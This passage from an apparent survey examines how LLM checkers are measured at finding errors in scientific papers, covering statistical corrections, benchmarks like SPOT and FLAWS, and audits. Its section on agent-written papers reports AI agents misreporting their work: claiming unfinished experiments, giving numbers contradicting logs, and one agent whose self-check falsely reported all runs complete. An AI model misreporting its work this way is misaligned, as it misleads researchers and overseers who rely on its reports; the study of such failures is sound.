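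Using judges from several companies helps show whether a judge favours its own model family. In the audit of video citations, there was little sign that Gemini 3 Flash favoured claims written by another Gemini model. It was more lenient than GPT-5.2, but it agreed with Grok on more than 96% of claims, and Grok missed more of the unsupported claims that people found.

### From flags to the number of errors

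Sometimes the aim is to estimate how many errors a collection of papers contains, rather than to find each one. The number of flags is a poor estimate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. Let *p* be the share of claims that are wrong. The checker correctly flags a share of recall × *p* and wrongly flags a share of (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*), so

flagged share = recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

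Take 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, and a checker with a recall and specificity of 0.9. It flags 0.9 × 50 = 45 of the wrong claims and 0.1 × 950 = 95 of the correct ones. That makes 140 flags, or 14% of the claims, although only 5% are wrong. Precision is 45/140, or 32%. It depends strongly on how common errors are, even if the checker stays the same:

| Share of claims that are wrong | True flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Precision |
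|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A precision of 90% on a balanced test set is a poor predictor of how the checker will do on published papers, where most claims are presumably correct. To reach 90% precision when 5% of claims are wrong, the checker would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it for medical screening in 1978:

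*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%, which is the true share. The correction recovers only the number of errors, so someone would still have to read all 140 flags to find the 45 real ones.

### When the correction fails

The correction needs accurate values for recall and specificity, which researchers estimate from a *calibration set* of items labelled by both people and the checker. Small mistakes in these values matter most when errors are rare. If the checker flagged 10 of 100 correct calibration items, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Even with recall known exactly, 140 flags in 1,000 claims would then be consistent with anything from no errors to about 107. At a false-alarm rate of 18%, the formula gives a negative number of errors. With 1,000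 correct calibration items and the same proportion flagged, the estimated number of errors would range from about 26 to 71.

The weaker the checker, the more an error in the flagged share changes the estimate. The denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags correct and incorrect items equally often. A one-point error in the flagged share changes the estimate by 1/*J* points, which is 1.25 points when *J* = 0.8. GPT-5's results in the kappa example give a *J* of only 0.12, so the same error would change the estimate by more than 8 points.

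The error rates must also hold for the items being checked. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows what can happen when they do not. Judges graded biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, and the table gives several estimates of that lead.

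| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The wrong model scored higher on the raw verdicts, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models more than doubled the apparent gap. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of that bias but left an interval too wide to be useful.

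Someone estimating errors in published papers could make the same mistake by using error rates measured in another field, or on planted errors that are easier to find than natural ones. Checking that the rates look similar is not always enough. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in *J* could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

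PPI++, the only method in the table to put Gemma ahead, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = error share in the human-labelled sample + λ × (flagged share overall − flagged share in that sample)

PPI++ adjusts the error rate found by people using the checker's flags, and gives the adjustment a weight λ that depends on how informative the checker is. Suppose people find errors in 6% of a random sample of 200 claims. The checker flags 15% of that sample but 14% of all the claims, so the sample probably has a slightly higher error rate than the full set. With λ = 0.3, the estimate becomes 6% + 0.3 × (14% − 15%) = 5.7%. If the checker is nearly useless, λ falls towards 0 and the estimate approaches the 6% that people found. PPI++ still overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval missed the true value. It also needs new human labels for each model or collection.

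Neither method can correct mistakes in the human labels. If annotators overlook a certain kind of error, the corrected figure estimates the share of errors they would have found.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Lee, Zeng and colleagues note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) that studies typically report a judge's raw result without a confidence interval. They recommend correcting the result and giving an interval that includes uncertainty from both the judged items and the calibration set. In the earlier example, an interval based only on the 1,000 claims would treat the false-alarm rate as exactly 10%. If that rate came from 100 items, the interval would be much too narrow.

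Fiedler adds that authors should say whether their figures are raw or corrected, which method they used, how large the calibration set was, and whether its labels came from the same model or collection. They should report recall, specificity and *J* with intervals. When they compare two models, they should also report the difference in *J*, because the judge may be better at grading one of them. Fiedler warns against trying several estimators and picking the most favourable result. When *J* is low or differs between the models, authors should weaken their claims. In the biology test, the low *J* for Gemma's answers was a sign of the problem before anyone compared the two models.

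## Finding known errors in papers

To measure recall in finding errors in papers, researchers need papers with known errors. They can collect errors that authors later admitted, or plant errors in sound papers. Each method leaves out some kinds of errors.

### Collected errors and planted errors

Collected errors are real mistakes that got past the authors and often past reviewers. But somebody had to notice them, so the answer key leaves out the errors that are hardest to find. The records can also be vague. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint site arXiv. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, point out that the withdrawal notes often don't identify the exact error. A model may also have read the notes during training.

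Authors correct many mistakes without withdrawing the paper, so corrections can supply a longer list of known errors than withdrawals can. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a test with 717 issues in 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis. The average is about 3.6 issues per paper, even though the test excludes typos, style and routine gaps in the algebra. Most of the issues were identified from changes in later versions of the preprints.

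Researchers who plant errors in papers know exactly what they changed and can plant as many errors as they like. They also largely control how hard the errors are to find. The models caught almost everything in Litvak's first batch, so he made the errors subtler. He spread them evenly over a list of error types, but nobody knows how common each type is in real papers.

A planted change may also be too trivial to count as an error. Biswas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plant errors in accepted conference papers. Two people inspected a sample and agreed that 22 of the changes were errors a reviewer should raise and that 9 were too minor to mention. For *SciReview*, experts in each field planted the errors.

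Neither kind of answer key lists every error in a paper. If a checker flags a real error that isn't in the key, the researchers either count it as a false alarm or ignore it. Precision on these tests is also a poor guide to precision on ordinary papers, where errors are presumably rarer.

### SPOT and its 91 admitted errors

Son and colleagues released SPOT, a collection of 83 papers, in May 2025. They drew on withdrawn preprints and on PubPeer, a website where readers point out flaws in published work. They used GPT-4o to pick out 27,233 cases in which a comment pointed to a specific part of a paper, then dropped older papers and errors that a reader could not detect from the paper alone, which left 273 cases. From these they kept only errors that the authors had acknowledged and that human annotators could still see in the paper, so the final set consists of unusually clear cases.

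Of the 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated figures and 18 are mismatched values. Duplicated figures would have dominated the set if the team had not removed some, so the overall scores depend partly on that choice.

A flag counted as correct if it gave the right location and GPT-4.1 classified it as describing the same error. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 10.1%, and the other eight models had 6% or less. These rates imply that o3 found about 19 of the 91 errors and raised about 315 flags, or roughly four per paper. With that many flags, its precision could not have exceeded 29% even if it had found every error.

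Some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been right. Gemini flagged a surface area that one paper gave in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres, which made it 10,000 times too small. This was probably a real typo. Experts who reviewed flags on a few papers in mathematics and materials science found no other such case, so the team treated the answer key as complete, but a few papers are weak evidence for that. If one in ten of o3's unmatched flags had been right, its precision would have been about 15%.

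The experts also saw flags that were plainly mistaken. In the same materials paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M used in the experiments. The first figure is the acid's concentration in the final mixture, and the second is its concentration before mixing. In a mathematics paper withdrawn because of a gap in two theorems, o3 and Gemini flagged only the one section that the gap did not affect.

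#### Repeated runs

Each model read every paper eight times. On average, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. The single-run rate is uncertain by a few points, because by the paper's definitions it should equal the recall of 21.1%. The four-run rate would have been 18.4% if o3 had found the same errors every time, and 1 − (1 − 0.184)⁴, or 56%, if every error had the same independent chance of being found in each run. So some errors were easier for o3 to find than others, but one run still missed about half of what four runs found.

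The type of error mattered even more. Over four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and under 5% of the errors in equations and proofs. Without the duplicated figures, o3's four-run score would have been about 54%.

### Newer models on part of SPOT

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 26 of the SPOT papers, with 29 equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%) in a single call. Google's tool, PAT, found 26 errors (89.7%) using the same model. PAT divides a paper into segments and reviews each one with the whole paper available, using more compute on the harder segments. It then merges the reports and checks them with web search.

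The paper lists these results beside the original best score of 21.1%, which makes the progress look larger than it was. The original score covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated figures that o3 never found. The new grader was also more lenient, because it accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not directly comparable with the original scores.

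Gemini 2.5 Pro is a closer comparison. It found 36.4% of SPOT's equation and proof errors over four runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% in one run. The newer model is probably better, though differences in grading and a slightly different set of errors account for some of the gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested on only 29 errors, so its true rate could be from about 38% to 72%. Its training data may also have included the withdrawal notes.

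PAT's advantage over the single call is firmer evidence, because both used the same model, papers and grader. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about linear maps, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

This test measured only recall, and Jayaram and colleagues explain why that can mislead. In their example, a model lists 10 issues per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical error. After ten runs, somebody has to read about 100 issues, and the chance that the critical error is among them is still only 65% if the runs are independent.

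### FLAWS and errors that a model had missed

To build FLAWS, released in November 2025, Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers accepted at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed a paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages to undermine each claim. The researchers instructed the models to introduce a conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the paper alone.

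Each model then screened its own errors. The table shows how many remained after each step.

| Step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Model judged the error valid | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Model judged it not too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Program found the passage to replace | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Model failed to find the error in a search | 1,560 | 632 |
| Altered paper compiled as a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |

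In the search step, a fresh copy of the model was told that the paper contained an error and looked for it. GPT-5 found 53% of its remaining errors and Gemini 47%, and the team discarded these. They then picked one error per paper, which left 448 papers with Gemini's errors and 265 with GPT-5's, for a total of 713 pairs of papers and errors.

Five models searched the PDFs and returned up to ten passages each, with the most serious first. A passage counted as correct if the model that had inserted the error judged that it matched, or if its wording was close enough to a passage containing the error. The measure of closeness was

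similarity = 1 − (words to add, remove or replace) / (words in the longer passage)

and the threshold was 0.5. Suppose the planted error is "Method B beats Method A on both datasets" and a model flags "Method B beats Method A on Dataset 1". Two of the eight words differ, so the similarity is 0.75 and the flag counts as correct, even though the flagged sentence is true.

The scoring worked well in practice. In 253 cases where two annotators agreed with each other, it gave credit six times when the annotators gave none and withheld credit once when they gave it. But the score depends only on the location a model flags, so a model can get credit for flagging the right passage for the wrong reason.

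The table shows the share of planted errors found, in percent, and the average number of passages returned.

| Model | First passage | Top three | Top ten | Passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 21.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 3.8 |

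Much of GPT-5's and DeepSeek's lead in the top-ten column comes from returning more passages. If each of GPT-5's successes involved one passage, only about one in twenty of its passages pointed to the planted error. However, the models were asked for the ten most significant errors, and some of the other passages may have contained real flaws.

The screening lowers every score. Suppose a model finds 90% of 500 easy errors and 20% of 500 hard ones, or 55% overall. If another, equally good model has already removed the errors it found, 50 easy errors and 400 hard ones remain, and the original model finds only 28% of them. So GPT-5's score of 39.1% on FLAWS does not mean that it would miss 61% of all planted errors.

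GPT-5 also found 30.9% of its own errors in the final test, although it had missed all of them during screening. The final scoring was more lenient, but the result probably also reflects the variation between runs seen in SPOT.

### Errors in reports of clinical trials

Models scored much higher in a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026 by a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The team tested 15 models on two sets of manuscripts, according to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article in the Russian science magazine N+1. One set came from an earlier study of 607 human reviewers. The models might have seen that study in training, so the team built a second set from randomized trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error.

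The models found 53% to 99% of the errors, and the human reviewers found about 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, finding 96% overall and up to 99% in the newer papers, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish article on the preprint's second version. Its high score on the newer papers makes it unlikely that its results came only from having memorized the older ones.

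The human figure has a narrower basis, a 2008 study of three papers whose reviewers did not know that the papers contained planted errors. Models told to look for errors would have an advantage over those reviewers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that a prompt focused on verification raised one older model's detection rate from 14–18% to 25%. A fair comparison would give today's reviewers the 2026 papers and the same instructions as the models.

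Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key, with the reviewers' identities hidden. Both come from Anthropic, which also makes the top-scoring model, so they might have recognized its style and favoured its reviews. But GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI, scored 94%, so any favouritism probably had little effect on the main result.

The published figures are all detection rates, so a model could score 99% even if it listed the planted errors among dozens of mistaken objections. Гоменюк mentions no count of false alarms, and it is unclear whether the team measured them. Counting them would take more than the fixed key, because someone would have to decide whether each criticism outside the key was justified.

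### Why the percentages differ

The three tests measure different things:

| | SPOT | FLAWS | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | Mistakes admitted by authors | Planted by models | Planted |
| How the errors were chosen | Clear and confirmed | Missed by the model that wrote them | 14 set types |
| What counted as finding one | Right location and description | Right passage | Match with a fixed key |
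| Best result | 21.1% | 39.1% within ten passages | 96% overall |
| Best model | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The rise from 21% to 96% doesn't measure 18 months of progress. Checking a trial report for a flawed randomization procedure is a different task from finding a gap in a proof, and FLAWS removed errors that models found easily.

The share of errors a model finds can depend heavily on which papers it checks, even with the same instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 with a structured review procedure found 61.3% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81.1% of those in machine-learning papers. A version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 91.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by writing and running Python checks.

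Progress is easier to see when different models take the same test. Litvak's results for his 100 planted errors include several generations:

| System | Errors found | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
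| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |

GPT-5.5 found more errors than GPT-5.4, while Claude Opus 4.8 found fewer than the older Opus 4.6. Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors. The systems that found more errors also tended to comment more, so a higher score can come from making more comments as well as from better judgment. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made about 51 comments per paper. *K2-Horizon* has the same problem because its scoring doesn't penalize extra reports. GPT-6 Astra made about 15 reports per paper there, compared with 2 to 7 for the other models.

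Even so, there is good evidence of progress. The best models of early 2025 missed most of SPOT's errors, including many equation errors that a 2026 model can now find in a single call. The size of the improvement is unclear, and measuring it would require rerunning the full tests with the original grading. To measure precision as well, experts would have to check the reported errors that aren't in the answer key.

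### Errors that every system missed

Litvak found more errors by combining different systems than by rerunning the same one. Running each general-purpose model three times revealed no additional errors, whereas repetition did help Son and colleagues. Together, the general-purpose models found 91 of the 100 errors, and adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93, though each added checker also adds false alarms.

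The seven remaining errors were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (a public plan made before the study) and about whether the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. No system flagged the missing statements, though without them a reader can't rule out that the authors tried several analyses and published only the most favourable.

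## Auditing papers whose errors are unknown

An *audit* runs a checker on papers for which nobody has a list of errors. Experts can estimate the checker's precision on those papers by judging which of its flags are correct. An audit cannot measure recall, because the errors the checker missed remain unknown. A paper with no flags may therefore still contain errors.

Auditors can estimate the number of missed errors only by making assumptions. They can plant errors in similar papers, as in the tests described earlier, or compare two checkers. If one checker finds 40 real errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common, the first has found two-thirds of the errors that the second found. If it also found two-thirds of all errors, the papers would contain 60 errors, including 10 that neither checker found. But models often miss the same errors, which makes this estimate too low.

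### Objective errors in AI papers

In December 2025, Bianchi and colleagues reported running their GPT-5 checker on 2,500 papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. They limited it to *objective errors*, which have a clear right or wrong answer, such as a miscalculation, an invalid step in a proof or a sentence that contradicts a table. They told it to ignore novelty, writing quality and the design of experiments.

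The checker flagged an average of 4.66 errors per paper, more than half of them in mathematics or formulas. The average rose from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025, and from 5.0 to 5.5 at TMLR between 2022–23 and 2025.

To measure precision, the team divided 60 of the papers among themselves and reviewed all 316 flags on them. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The reviewers had built the checker and saw its argument for each flag before deciding, which probably raised the figure somewhat. They also chose the 60 papers from those with at least one "potentially substantive" flag, for an error that could change a result or mislead a typical reader. Only about 27% of the papers had such a flag, so the precision on the other 73% is unknown.

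The checker was less reliable at judging how serious an error was. Of the 263 confirmed errors, it marked 76 as substantive and the reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were marked by both. So at most 82% of the checker's substantive flags were right, and the share is lower if it also gave that label to any of the 53 false alarms. The share of papers with at least one flag that it marked as substantive was lowest at ICLR (23.8%), higher at NeurIPS (30.8%) and highest at TMLR (36.0%), and these figures include its mistakes.

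False alarms alone are unlikely to explain the rise over time. If 83.2% of the NeurIPS flags were right in 2021, the checker found about 3.2 real errors per paper that year. For that number to be the same in 2025, the share of correct flags would have had to fall to 54%. Longer papers don't fully explain the rise either, because it remained when the team gave the checker only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. But the checker could also be better at finding errors in newer papers, for instance if its training data covered their topics more thoroughly.

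Even with a narrow definition of error, some flags can't be verified from the paper alone. One ICLR paper described a dataset of 30 million pairs, and the checker flagged the number as wrong, giving the real size as about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the size in training. The reviewer confirmed the error, but the flag would have been just as definite if the checker had recalled the wrong size.

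At least one flag appeared on 2,481 of the 2,500 papers, or 99.2%. The headline of a Chinese news article by 程 (2026), *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, changes this to 99.2% of top journals having problems. Most of the flagged papers probably contain a real error, since a typical paper had several flags and most of the reviewed flags were correct. But the figure counts a wrong cross-reference the same as an invalid proof, so it is weak evidence of whether the papers' results hold.

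### "Clear errors" in almost every article

A checker can reach a similar percentage with much weaker evidence. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models whether each of some 34,000 articles from eight MDPI journals contained "any clear errors in the design or application of its research methods", and told them to leave out errors they were unsure about. The table shows the percentage of usable answers that were yes.

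| Journal | DeepSeek R1 70B | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanities* | 58 | 58 | 97 |
| *Fractal and Fractional* | 64 | 89 | 99 |
| *Molecules* | 78 | 80 | 97 |
| *Social Science* | 81 | 91 | 99 |
| *Electronics* | 81 | 90 | 99 |
| *Agronomy* | 85 | 91 | 99 |
| *Healthcare* | 86 | 94 | 99 |
| *Sustainability* | 86 | 95 | 100 |

Thelwall concludes that the choice of model matters much more than the journal. That is true of seven of the journals, where averages range from 80% to 99% across models but only from 84% to 94% across journals. *Humanities* is an exception, averaging 71%, perhaps because a question about research methods fits fewer of its articles.

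Gemma gave nearly all the articles the same answer, so its answers are almost useless for finding faulty ones. Thelwall checked some of the claimed errors in 30 articles. Some were wrong, and others were right but minor, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex to settle. The check was informal, so it gives no precision figure to compare with the 83.2% that Bianchi and colleagues found.

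The two checkers also had different tasks. Whether a formula follows from the line above has one answer, but almost any study could have had a larger sample or a better control group, and a model that must answer yes or no can label any such limitation an error. Asking for "clear" errors did not prevent this. However, the models were older and smaller than GPT-5, so a stronger model might label fewer limitations as errors.

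### Counterexamples to theorems

Mathematics allows a stricter test. A theorem applies to every case it covers, so a single *counterexample*, a case where its claim fails, refutes it. In October 2026, the evaluation project MathArena had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich who took part, describes the study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026).

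The study put each paper into one of four classes. The percentages imply these counts:

| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 234 (35.67%) | 83 (60.58%) |
| Edge: the intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30.49%) | 22 (16.06%) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.95%) | 2 (1.46%) |
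| Total | 656 | 137 |

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Read literally, the theorems in 64% of the earlier papers included a false statement, but only 6% of the papers had a problem with a central claim. A theorem that fails only when a set is empty would probably count as an edge case, and most mathematicians would ignore the flaw.

Gehrunger mentions a step that verified each counterexample and graded its severity, but does not say whether people or a model did this. The omission matters more for the grades than for the counterexamples, because the line between "minor" and "major" is a matter of judgment, while another mathematician can check the counterexamples.

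At the earlier rate, the 137 later papers would have had about eight major errors instead of two. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, especially since the share of papers with any counterexample also fell, from 64% to 39%. But two cases are too few to estimate the new rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

Gehrunger thinks the fall most likely happened because authors had begun checking their papers with AI before posting and fixing the errors it found. Colleagues had told him that they do this, and over a quarter of arXiv papers in those two months included an acknowledgement of AI use. He also suggests that recent papers are partly written by AI, and that errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for a model to find.

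Under the first explanation the papers have improved, while under the second their errors have only become harder to detect. The second fits this method less well, since a counterexample refutes a theorem however convincing its proof is, but it could still apply if the model stopped searching sooner when a proof was persuasive. Neither explanation easily accounts for the whole fall if only the papers that acknowledged AI use changed. If a quarter of the papers had lost all their counterexamples and the rest had stayed the same, 48% would still have had one. Undeclared use may therefore have been common, though 137 papers are weak evidence for that. Mathematicians could help to distinguish between the explanations by searching a sample of the later papers for errors that the model missed.

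Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. If someone shows him a counterexample, such as a lemma failing for *n* = 2, he can verify it in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He points out that he doesn't know how many mistakes the model missed.

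One of the five was in a paper he had co-written. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a mistake in the proof of a theorem, though according to the model the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same problem months earlier. A search for counterexamples would have missed this mistake, because a true theorem has no counterexamples, even if its published proof is wrong. MathArena's 6% therefore leaves out faulty proofs of true theorems, which the checker built by Bianchi and colleagues was meant to catch.

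### The astrophysics audit

In November 2026, Casey Handmer said on X that he had used Claude Opus 5.5 to identify 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. By his account, the project indexed about 150,000 papers, looked for problems in 50,000 and examined thousands more in increasing depth. He wrote that the papers with major errors had many citations and that most of the errors had not been corrected.

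Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, replied a few days later in *In defense of astrophysics* (2026). Durrett explains that the check on 50,269 papers looked for problems such as retractions, text shared with other papers, leftover chatbot phrases and the stock language of paper mills, and found very little wrong. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of only 659 papers, the 200 most cited and another 459 from a later pass, which works out to about 1.3 major errors per paper. Dividing the errors by all 50,269 papers would understate the rate as fewer than one per 50 papers.

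Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few flags on papers he knew. The first on Handmer's list concerned a 2015 paper that simulated how the relation between a galaxy's mass and its heavy-element content changes over time. Astronomers infer that content from a galaxy's light and can calibrate the conversion in several ways. According to the flag, the simulation matched the observations only because the comparison mixed calibrations for galaxies at different distances.

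Torrey thought the claim that the simulation matched the observations was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and it was not an error. He found the audit's suggested correction barely readable. The correction also relied on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because each calibration has known uncertainties. Torrey's view carries some weight because he had co-written one of the papers that criticize the 2015 claim and had no obvious reason to defend it.

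The dispute is partly about what counts as an error. Whether a match is good enough to call agreement depends on the standards of the field, as does whether a result in a table is "substantially better" than another. Another alleged error was that a method for simulating supernovae does not conserve momentum exactly, contrary to the claim in the paper presenting it. This is closer to a counterexample, because a test calculation could compare the total momentum before and after the explosion.

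Durrett concludes that many of the 872 flagged errors are the model's own mistakes. The flags he discusses are reason enough not to treat the list as confirmed, but they can't be used to estimate what share of it is wrong, because Torrey picked papers he was familiar with and a critic naturally writes about the flags that fail. Even if five flags chosen at random had all been wrong, the share of wrong flags in the full list could still be as low as 48%.

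### Comparing papers with their code and logs

All these audits worked from the finished paper. If a table reports a score that the experiment never produced, a checker given only the table has nothing to compare the score with. Suppose the 66.2 for Method B on Dataset 2 came from a run with different settings, and the run described in the paper scored 64.0. The text and the table would agree, the averages would be right, and a program like statcheck would find no inconsistency.

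For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas that followed on from the scientists' own papers. Nine AI agents each ran experiments on 15 of these ideas and wrote up the results, producing 135 papers. A judge based on GPT-6 Astra compared every paper with its code and logs four times, using a list of conditions for each project.

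Of the 135 papers, 114 failed at least one condition of research integrity, according to the judge's majority verdicts. The table lists the main kinds of failure, which overlap, and the material normally needed to detect each one.

| Failure | Papers | Needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 | Code |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | Logs and result files |
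| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 | Logs |
| Data set aside for testing influenced the development | 23 | Code and logs |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Sometimes the paper alone |
| Wrong results for the older method used as a baseline | 15 | Logs, or the older paper |
| Results typed into the code and presented as calculated | 2 | Code |

A careful reader of the manuscript could catch a few of these errors, such as a conclusion that contradicts the paper's own table. The manuscript usually lacks the evidence needed to catch the three most common kinds.

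One agent, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, but gave it the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 projects and found that agents checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them.

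A paper failed if it broke a single condition, but 104 of the 135 would still have failed if they had needed to meet only 90% of the conditions. The choice of judge affected the failure rate more than this threshold did. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5 under slightly different file-access rules, and twice as many passed as with the first judge, GPT-6 Astra. If passes doubled across the whole set, about 93 papers would still fail. GPT-6 Astra had also written 15 of the papers it judged, and 11 of those passed, the best result of any agent. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the groups of agents in the same order, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for OpenAI's lead.

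#### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand to find out what was wrong with the numbers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. The rest were not in the files.

Looking for a number anywhere in the files is therefore a poor test, and it accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed values. The team built a deterministic checker that also compares the words around the number. It takes the sentence or table labels near the number in the paper, and the labels attached to each matching value in the result files, and calculates

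score = words in common / (√(words in either) × √(words near the claim))

If nine words surround the claim and a four-word label shares three of them, the score is 3 / (√10 × √9) = 0.32. The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, numbers that differ slightly from the real one. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the claim only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

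In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. An output file contained 0.87487 under a label for that quantity, so the checker certified the claim. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000. That number occurred 24 times in its files, but the best match, a training setting, scored 0.11, and the checker rejected the claim. The human annotator also judged that the value came from the wrong source.

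The second case is a reason for caution about the "four in five". An agent's files can hold thousands of numbers, so the annotators may count an invented value as misattributed because it matches one of them by chance. They may also count a value as invented when the agent calculated it but didn't save it.

Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims the checker certified (92%). But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and annotators could also trace most of the uncertified ones (57% in one sample and 72% in another). Treating an uncertified claim as false would therefore be wrong more often than not. A language model given the same evidence recognized more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

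#### Published code

Papers written by people have similar gaps between text and code. 程 describes an audit in which an American company had an AI agent try to reproduce the results of papers selected for talks at ICML 2026. Among the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agent reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight. The main advantage one paper claimed for its method was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% had been trained in the released model.

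A failure to reproduce a result is weaker evidence than that mismatch. Some projects had missing files, software had changed, and four papers relied on models that are no longer available. The agent may also have made mistakes. Most journals don't collect the kind of logs that Lee and colleagues could inspect, so an auditor of ordinary papers often can't tell whether a number is wrong or just undocumented.

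### Reviewing the flags

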